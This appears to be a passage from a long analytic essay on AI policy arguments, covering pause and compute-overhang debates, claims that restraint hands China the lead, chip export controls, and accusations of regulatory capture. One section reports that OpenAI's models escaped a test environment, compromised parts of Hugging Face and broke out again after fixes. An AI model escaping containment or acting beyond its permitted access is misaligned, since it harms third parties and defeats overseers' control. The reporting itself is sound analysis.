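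Barnett states each step of his argument and admits he is uncertain, and his evidence on prices is easy to check. His conclusion applies to a ban lasting decades. He was unsure about the merits of a brief pause and had no objection to many other kinds of AI regulation. Even under a long ban, some of the trends he describes would weaken, because fewer people would be paid to improve chips and algorithms if they could not use the results. He also accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, so his view depends on his judgement that the case for such a catastrophe was still too abstract.

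Heninger replied that ordinary regulation had made nuclear plants so expensive that the United States started up almost no newly planned ones in the 45 years after 1978. People in 1978 would have been astonished, he argued, and might have assumed that only a war or a dictatorship could cause such a halt. Human cloning and large-scale experiments on cooling the climate have also made little progress, even though there is no world government to stop them. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies, so inspectors could start there. But software is easier to copy than a reactor, and Heninger conceded that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on making them. His examples cover about 50 years, so they show that a long halt need not bring tyranny, but they are little evidence of whether one could last for centuries.

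### Altman's chips and the 2026 debate

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for chip production. Critics quickly pointed to the post from a year earlier and argued that if plentiful compute makes takeoff faster, OpenAI should not be adding more. By 2025 the company had signed computing deals reportedly worth as much as $1.5 trillion.

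Altman's defenders answered that an overhang consists of *unused* capacity. If developers use each new chip immediately, capability rises steadily and they learn as they go. This distinction is fair, and it preserves the case against a pause. It gives less support to the claim that an early start means a slow takeoff, because the first AGI would still arrive in a world with more chips on which to run copies of it and train its successors. The chip plans are reason to doubt that the fear of overhang guided OpenAI's decisions, but they don't show how large a jump would follow a pause.

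The argument returned in spring 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. According to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, legislators in at least 12 states had already introduced similar moratoria. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argued that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He thought the world was lucky that developers had made each technical breakthrough about as early as the available chips allowed, which left little overhang, and that several private companies in democracies led the field. A pause, he argued, would put both advantages at risk. He especially feared a "second-best" pause that applied only in the US, passed by politicians before an election without the international treaty it needed. Talent and money would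 then regroup elsewhere.

Critics replied that a pause is meant to gain time for safety work, and that Leicht treated it as a way to reset AI development. They also thought overhang would matter little compared with the acceleration they expected once AI systems do AI research without people. Leicht answered that a pause would hurt investors, and that whoever resumed the work might choose methods that governments found harder to monitor.

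That answer weakens the hardware version of the overhang argument. If a pause wrecked the market for AI chips, as Leicht expected, few new chips would pile up, and the lower-risk rows of the table would apply. A moratorium on data centres would also limit the overhang by stopping companies from installing the chips. Leicht's stronger objection is therefore about who would develop AI after a pause and by what methods, which is a different countervailing risk and harder to estimate.

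### OpenAI's 2026 pauses and the role of algorithms

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Engineers used the time to isolate test environments from the internet and extend model monitoring, and they moved safety research to the new environments first.

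On 26 September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had broken out again the previous weekend despite the improvements. The second pause lasted until 1 October.

These episodes show that a leading developer can stop important training for a specific safety purpose, keep studying its strongest models in the meantime, and then resume training. A company that already has a new model when it stops can still learn from it, whereas Belrose had assumed that a pause would cut researchers off from models stronger than the last permitted one. The second escape suggests that two weeks was too short to achieve the safety purpose.

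However, the pauses are almost worthless as a test of overhang. At the growth rates used above, two weeks of missed progress is about 11% of effective compute, too little for anyone to notice in the next model. The pauses also left rival developers and much of OpenAI's own research free to continue. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. Nobody had to enforce the pauses, so they provide no evidence about the risk of tyranny.

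At the growth rates in the two-year example, an overhang would come more from unused ideas for better algorithms than from idle chips. In an ordinary year, better chips and higher spending together multiply effective compute by about 2.6 (1.32 × 2), while better algorithms multiply it by six. Even if spending tripled each year, chips and spending together would multiply it by only about four. But the ideas might not keep coming during a pause, because researchers need chips to test them.

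A ban on only the largest training runs might leave most progress untouched, and so cause little delay and no large jump. A government would also have to restrict experiments and chip purchases to get the long delay and small jump in the last row of the table. That would be a far larger intervention than the pause letter proposed, and the government would have to monitor more people as training became cheaper.

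## The claim that restraint hands the lead to China

An American law doesn't bind companies in China. Opponents of restriction argued that if the United States held its developers back, Chinese ones would catch up or overtake them, and that the Chinese government would use the advantage to spy on people, censor them and threaten other countries. In the formula, this harm belongs under ΔC, the rise in countervailing risks.

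The argument counts against a particular rule only if the rule slows American developers enough to matter, Chinese developers do not slow down as well, and losing the lead causes some harm. Its best-known proponents described the harm at length but said much less about the other conditions.

### From Andreessen to Vance

Near the end of his June 2023 essay, Andreessen warned that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to spread it abroad through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. He proposed Ronald Reagan's strategy toward the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose." He supported his account of the government's aims with links to China's 2017 national AI plan and to reporting on Chinese surveillance, but he did not estimate how large the American lead was or how much any rule would reduce it.

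Andreessen also argues in his essay that banning AI would be futile because it is the easiest material in the world to come by, just "math and code", and he wants no barriers to open-source AI. But if AI spreads that easily, it will spread to China too, and American developers will struggle to keep a lead with or without regulation.

Sam Altman made a version of this argument in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. He wrote that the world could have AI led by the United States and its allies or AI led by authoritarian governments, and that "there is no third option". He warned that authoritarian governments leading in AI would force American companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons. Altman used China mainly as a reason for governments to do more. He wanted better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clear export rules, and international safety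 norms, which he thought would require the United States to keep talking to China. He did not ask for lighter regulation, and he told Axios (2024) that both Washington and state governments needed to act with more urgency. An analyst in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. That is possible, but Altman also mentioned an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy.

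Vice President JD Vance treated the competition as a reason to regulate less. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he also credited America's "open regulatory environment" for its lead and expected more than half of the $700 billion that the world might spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States. Those figures are consistent with his explanation, but the United States also has the largest technology companies and the deepest capital markets, which could explain them too.

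Vance detailed the burdens of European laws on online content and privacy, but he did not explain how an AI safety rule would help a rival. He never named China, though he warned against partnership with "authoritarian regimes" and promised to keep American chips from adversaries. His call for more power plants was better supported. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) identifies electricity as the area where China is ahead, but rules that require testing AI models don't prevent anyone from building power plants.

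### OpenAI's submission to the White House

A month after Vance's speech, OpenAI answered the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, signed the 15-page submission on 13 March. It contains the most detailed version of the China argument from any frontier developer. Lehane listed four Chinese advantages: the state's power to marshal resources, its influence over countries that borrow from it, and what he called "regulatory arbitrage" and "copyright arbitrage". He blamed the last two on the laws of democratic countries.

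Lehane used "regulatory arbitrage" to mean that American states can enforce AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so only the American companies bear the full burden. The point about enforcement is reasonable, since California can fine a company in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou. But the size of the burden also matters, and Lehane wrote only that such laws "could" be burdensome and "may" weaken competitiveness.

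Lehane's one figure was a count of 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That count is a poor measure of the burden on developers, because many of the bills would never pass and they covered everything from training data to hiring. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, cited a count of 741 from the R Street Institute, a think tank, and noted that many of the bills overlapped, such as those on discrimination by AI in Texas and California. Lehane's only example of a state rule on the safety of frontier models was SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed six months earlier. He did not estimate what compliance would cost or how many weeks of the American lead it would use up.

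Lehane did give such figures elsewhere in the document. He wrote that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards, and that a transmission line can take ten years or more. Readers can check these numbers and decide whether the delay is worth it. He gave no comparable figures for state laws, although he wanted the federal government to override them and offer companies a voluntary partnership instead.

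Lehane cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, as his evidence about the lead. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first such model. He judged R1 "at best on par with several US models", but concluded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

R1 was good evidence that the lead was short, but not that regulation had shortened it, since Congress had passed no law on frontier models and SB 1047 had failed. DeepSeek's progress was also not quite as startling as the headlines suggested. The widely reported training cost of under $6 million covered only the final run for an earlier model, V3, and left out research and the purchase of chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that January, Dario Amodei argued that V3 was roughly in line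 with the usual fall in the cost of a given level of AI capability.

Casey Newton, in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, objected that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became known. OpenAI wanted freedom to train on copyrighted work, and Meta wanted no export controls on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic also cited DeepSeek, but to support government testing. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even plainly malicious ones. New evidence can support an old proposal, so Newton's point about timing doesn't refute any of these proposals. But each company still had to connect R1 to its proposal. Anthropic did so with a test of the model, while OpenAI relied on a prediction.

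The prediction was about copyright. American courts had not settled whether training a model on copyrighted work is "fair use", which needs no permission. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use such work regardless, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". This was the submission's boldest claim, and he did not estimate how much worse American models would be without that work or what licences would cost.

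Newton called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for data. He also disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic and that he co-hosted a podcast at the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI. More than 400 Hollywood figures told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licences like any other industry. OpenAI had already signed paid agreements with several publishers, including News Corp and the Financial Times, though licensing a large part of the internet would be far harder.

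Lehane's prediction is untested because its condition has not been met. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and Meta on the use of books for training, although one found that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle its case, yet it was still among the leading developers in late 2026.

### How much of the lead a rule would cost

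Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. American companies have made every model that has led the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other measures make the American lead look smaller. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance. That doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, because a small difference in score can still take months to make up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked third in the world on one independent index. In November, the China analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. So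 Lehane was right that the lead was short, but it had not closed 20 months after he described it as narrowing.

The table compares rules using a rough calculation that assumes a seven-month American lead and restrictions that apply only to American developers. It shows the lead a year later, first if Chinese developers keep their pace and then if they slow down by half as much as the Americans.

| Effect on American developers | Lead if China keeps its pace | Lead if China slows by half as much |
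|---|---|---|
| A single delay of one week | 6.8 months | 6.9 months |
| Development is 5% slower all year | 6.4 months | 6.7 months |
| A six-month halt | 1 month | 4 months |

The China argument is therefore a serious objection to a halt that applies only in America. It has much less force against a duty to publish a safety plan or report test results, unless someone shows that the duty would cause months of delay. Even a permanent slowdown of 5% would take more than 11 years to erase a seven-month lead. An opponent could reply that many small duties add up, which the figure of 781 bills was presumably meant to suggest. They may well add up, but the opponent would need to estimate the total delay.

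Even a short delay would matter more if AI began to improve itself very quickly, since a month could then bring a great deal of progress. Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organization, considers that possibility in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (October 2026), and argues that the main American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, not a few months of research. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, a country with more chips can run more of them, so the United States could slow down for safety and still move faster later. This works only if China doesn't get the chips, as Parrack acknowledges in discussing what would happen if export controls failed. So far, however, a computing advantage of about seven to one, by Wang's estimate, has gone with a lead of less than a year.

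In November 2026, Epoch AI examined one part of this gap by studying Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many Huawei chips they held. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, or between 3% and 12% across the range. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, and a comparison of single sites can't measure a country's total, but like the national estimates, this one shows a large American advantage in hardware.

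### Whether China would slow down too

Chinese developers also face regulation. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard issued that year, companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check that their models refuse forbidden ones. DeepSeek developed R1 under this system, so a company can evidently undergo some checks before release and still stay within a few months of the leaders.

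But these rules are largely about censorship, and they exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. They don't limit the training of large models. Chinese regulators also seem to worry about falling behind. Their first draft in 2023 required developers to guarantee that training data was true and accurate, but the final version required only effective measures to improve its quality. Beijing may therefore not copy an American pause. A verifiable international pause like the one the 2023 letter proposed would answer the objection, if China agreed and kept its word.

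Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) describes three American inputs on which Chinese companies had relied: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the answers of American models, which the companies used to train their own. If American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. This would probably not slow them much during a short halt, because a developer that is seven months behind still has seven months of existing work to copy. The table's four-month figure for a halt is therefore likely too optimistic. The dependence would matter more over several years.

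### What a smaller lead would change

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that American executives had shown little evidence for their claim that China's government was racing to build superintelligence. He said its policy concentrated on using AI across the economy. He and Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that talk of a race can itself do harm by persuading each side to cut corners on safety before the other does. Both sides then see restraint as reckless, even if neither had planned to race.

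Later work partly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, limited resources and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete on kinds of progress other than frontier capability. But some Chinese companies do aim at the frontier. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company's goal was artificial superintelligence, and the company behind Kimi K3 was evidently still pursuing capability. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is strongest on what the American speakers had failed to show about Beijing's intentions.

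It also helps Lehane's argument, because if the two countries are competing mainly over who puts AI to use, state laws on AI in hiring, insurance or medicine could matter more to that competition than a safety law for a handful of frontier developers. Lehane did not make this distinction, and the one example he named was a safety law for frontier developers.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) raised a related worry about a 2024 manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought the free world's survival depended on reaching superintelligence first. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe this could justify almost anything, and compared the belief to the fears that drew the United States into Vietnam. But Kannegieter thought the stakes were exaggerated partly on the grounds that language models could not reason, a claim that now looks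 wrong.

The harms that Andreessen and Altman described do not all depend on who has the best model. Chinese companies were selling surveillance systems abroad before ChatGPT existed, and a government can read its citizens' messages with a year-old model. Only the change in risk counts, and being six months behind instead of seven would probably do very little to help China spy at home. A few weeks could matter in cybersecurity, because American defenders who get a powerful model first can use it to find and repair flaws before a rival has one that can exploit them. Altman's warning about cyberweapons could support this argument, but he did not develop it.

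### The dispute over chip exports

Fear of China also led some AI developers to argue *for* a restriction. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei, whose company Anthropic wanted tighter controls, argued in his DeepSeek essay that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, and that the controls would determine whether China could get them. In the submission in which he complained about state laws, OpenAI's Lehane also supported strict controls on chips for China and proposed extending them to parts for chipmaking.

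Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied with another risk-risk argument. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the spirit, energy and government support to develop faster. The target risk is that China obtains powerful chips, and the countervailing risk is that it learns to make them. As evidence, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. That drop reflects Nvidia's lost sales but doesn't show how many more chips China made because of the controls. Nvidia and Anthropic both had money at stake, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips and Anthropic competes with the developers that would buy them.

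By late 2026 the controls had preserved a large lead in hardware, as Anthropic had hoped. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's six million, and that its best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. In total, Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, mainly because its manufacturer cannot buy the machines that print the smallest circuits.

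The US lead over China has been much shorter in models than in hardware. One reason is that Chinese companies can rent chips they cannot buy. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, they will have remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's entire 2026 output would equal about 750,000 H100s if all its chips matched its newest one, which has half the performance of an H100.

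Huang's prediction has come partly true. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. This supports Huang's claim that many of Huawei's customers would buy from Nvidia without the controls. But China had been subsidizing its chip industry for years before 2022, so nobody can tell how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. A lack of fast memory and good manufacturing equipment also limits Huawei more than demand does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte to grow from nearly three times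 to nine.

A milder policy would therefore be to sell China some chips and keep the ban on chipmaking machines. President Trump moved in that direction in December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that wants to keep the controls, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. That is about four times Huawei's output for 2026. Even if the sales caused Huawei to make no chips that year, China would end the year with far more computing power than under a ban.

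The think tank also overreached when it wrote that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with a 25-fold gap unless the think tank started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's output.

Huang could still be right in the long run. The money Chinese companies spend on Huawei's chips today pays for better ones later, and a strong domestic industry would make any future American controls much less effective. Huawei plans to start stacking the circuits in its AI chips in 2030 to make up for their larger size, and Somala and Bye do not expect China to have its own advanced chipmaking machines until after 2030.

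## The claim that safety rules protect the largest companies

Unlike the China argument, another argument against restriction was about competition among American AI companies. Its proponents said that safety rules burden small companies more than large ones, and makers of open-weight models most of all. They argued that rules meant to prevent a catastrophe would therefore leave a few companies in control of AI, which they considered a danger in its own right. That danger is part of ΔC in the formula.

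The argument starts with fixed costs, which take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. If a safety rule cost every developer $1 million a year in staff and audits, it would take half the revenue of a company with $2 million in revenue, 2% at $50 million and 0.01% at $10 billion. A licensing requirement can have a larger effect, because a newcomer that fails to get a licence can't compete at all.

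Open-weight developers of any size face a different problem. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, so if a law holds it responsible for whatever strangers do with modified copies, it may be unable to comply however much it spends.

| Rule | Small developer, closed model | Large developer, open weights | Large developer, closed model |
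|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year of safety work for everyone | Heavy burden | Negligible | Negligible |
| The same, with an exemption below $500 million in revenue | None | Negligible | Negligible |
| A licence before training | Possible exclusion | Delay | Delay |
| Liability for modified copies | Little effect | Possibly prohibitive | Little effect |

For most of this period Meta was a large open-weight developer, so a rule that burdened open models would have hurt one of the richest companies in the world.

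### From bootleggers to "Little Tech"

Andreessen made this argument in June 2023, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Fortune (2023) explained that, in his version, devout Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining America, and bootleggers stood to get rich selling it illegally. Andreessen's AI bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to shield them from start-ups and open-source software. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, as a precedent. He wrote that the big banks had co-opted it and were now much larger. But several of them had bought failing rivals during the 2008 crisis, before the law existed, so their size is a poor measure of the law's effect.

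In the same essay for his firm, a16z, Andreessen says that some of the Baptists are bootleggers, because AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". By that standard, readers should discount Andreessen's claims too, since his firm owns stakes in companies that regulation might burden. A speaker's income is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarizes his proposal that large companies and start-ups should both build AI aggressively, as long as the government does not protect the large ones from competition. Much of his optimism depends on that condition. He argued that AI's owners would not keep all the gains, because competing sellers would cut prices until everybody could afford the product.

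Two well-known researchers made similar accusations that October. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source AI. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* adds that he called this fear a weapon for lobbyists. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, and said that their success would be a catastrophe because a few companies would control AI.

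The accusation had some basis. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable models, though he also said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. But people with nothing to sell also feared extinction. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported Geoffrey Hinton's reply to Ng that he had left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger. Not every large company spread the fear, either. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had largely dismissed it in an interview with Wired. Ng supported "thoughtful regulation", so his complaint was about particular rules.

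A wider group signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* that same autumn. The signatories included Ng, LeCun, a partner at a16z and the head of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who do not usually side with the industry, also signed. The statement concedes that people can abuse open models, but argues that they can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It also warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation has concentrated power in the past, but gives no example.

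In a statement for a Senate forum, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, objected to a restrictive licensing regime, which he thought would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. He said that good regulation would open up markets. In March 2024 Mozilla and other groups asked the Commerce Department to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. This comparison does not always favour openness. If a closed model refuses to help with a weapon and an open one can be retrained to comply, the open model's marginal risk depends on how useful that help is.

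Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, combined these points in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024). He wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If all models were closed, he argued, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, and universities and small businesses would not. He also thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. That is plausible for fraud or hacking, where defenders can run the same model on more machines. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute no matter how much computing power the defenders have.

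A few weeks earlier, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) had turned the argument into a political programme for start-ups, which they called "Little Tech", in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They wrote that companies, once successful, seek "a wall of laws and regulations" that newcomers cannot get past, and that government agencies were being allowed to treat AI as harshly as they had treated blockchain. They named no AI rule and did not estimate what one would cost a start-up. Their evidence of harm is that American productivity has grown more slowly since the 1970s, but the slowdown could have many causes and began long before anyone regulated AI.

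The agenda is also less hostile to large companies than its name suggests. It complains that regulators stop big companies from buying start-ups. Many investors get their money back through such purchases, but the purchases also put more of the industry under the control of its largest companies. Dave Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, attacked the document as a cover for the firm's own interests. Start-up investors and a dominant company, Microsoft, evidently wanted some of the same things. Four months after the agenda appeared, a16z's two founders issued a joint statement on AI policy with Nadella and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, titled *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

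### Capture by strict rules and by weak ones

Most of these speakers had in mind the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, in particular to keep out new competitors. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938. On this theory, a company that asks for a licensing system deserves suspicion.

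But a company can also capture policy by getting rules that are too weak, or none. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as industry influence that leads to policy that harms the public interest, which covers both kinds. They interviewed experts on AI policy in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak regulation or no regulation, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of those three thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers, because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses.

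Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had. This counts against the more confident accusations on both sides. But the sample was small, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees came from government, research and civil society, with no separate category for founders of start-ups, who would know most about barriers to entry.

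One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, did describe something close to Stigler's theory. The staffer said a large company may ask the government to turn its existing practices into law, which costs it little and forces its competitors to catch up. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies and investors who accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests, and cited Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. An essay on the forum LessWrong calls it *Reverse regulatory capture* when an industry complains of capture to avoid regulation. Identifying a possible motive does not refute a critic's argument about costs.

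### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025, replying to a post on X by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held Anthropic principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

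Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a longer rebuttal. Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei aligned himself with Vice President Vance, and that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended the company. Amodei's most useful point was about SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Anthropic had supported. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

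If complying costs $1 million a year, a company just above the revenue threshold pays 0.2% of its revenue and a start-up pays nothing. SB 53 is therefore a poor example of a law that severely harms start-ups. Sacks did not name a start-up that had suffered, and most of the hundreds of state AI bills introduced that year had little to do with Anthropic's concerns. The former staffer's theory fits SB 53 better. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic had published its own in 2023, so complying took little new work for Anthropic and possibly more for its rivals. But those rivals were companies such as Meta and xAI, which could easily afford to comply.

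### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence for the concentration argument comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%.

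The measure of concentration adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. If one company had half of a market and five equal rivals shared the rest, a 17% rise in this measure would mean the leader's share had grown to about 56%. In the study, much of the increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the increase in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, persisted.

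Christian Peukert and colleagues found a similar result in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, using data on about 110,000 websites. Most suppliers lost business after the law took effect, but Google lost relatively less and increased its share of the advertising and analytics markets. Two independent datasets therefore support the claim that a law aimed partly at big technology companies can strengthen them, at least for a time.

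The GDPR studies are a good reason to worry about broad rules on the use of AI. The GDPR covers companies of nearly every size, and websites chose their suppliers under the threat of fines. A hospital that had to answer for the AI it used might likewise prefer a famous supplier with a large legal department. The studies are much less relevant to a safety law that applies only to a handful of frontier developers, because such a law gives nobody a reason to avoid a small supplier.

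### Exemptions, and the companies that opposed the rules

Most large companies did not welcome strict rules, which is evidence against the claim that such rules protect them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European interviewees said that the biggest companies may have more control over these associations' decisions. The researchers also reported that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private.

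This is strong evidence that the industry as a whole did not want strict rules as a barrier to competitors. An individual company may still have wanted a particular rule, and a company could oppose a state bill while hoping for a federal licence that suited it better. Small developers also lobby for their own advantage. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company.

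Exempting smaller companies also causes problems. When a law defines large models by the amount of computing used to train them, it reaches smaller companies as chips get cheaper. At the rate of improvement used earlier for a pause, 1.32-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $25 million in five years. A threshold in dollars avoids this, but it exempts more powerful models every year, so the law reduces the risk it targets by less. A rule can also hurt the start-ups it exempts. Many build their products on open-weight models, which they would no longer get free from Meta if liability persuaded it to stop publishing its weights. This seems a better argument for Little Tech than the one about compliance costs.

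### Whether Meta kept its models open

Meta's commitment was conditional from the start. In 2024 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their capabilities changed qualitatively and releasing them no longer seemed responsible. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model to reason step by step, but did not release the weights. Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because only selected partners could use it through an API. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and began to do so on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a personal computer. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration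 the biggest AI risk* that he again warned about a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI, and argued that most other laboratories were building it for institutions instead of individuals. Fortune (2026) quoted his call to remove the "hurdles" facing American open-source models.

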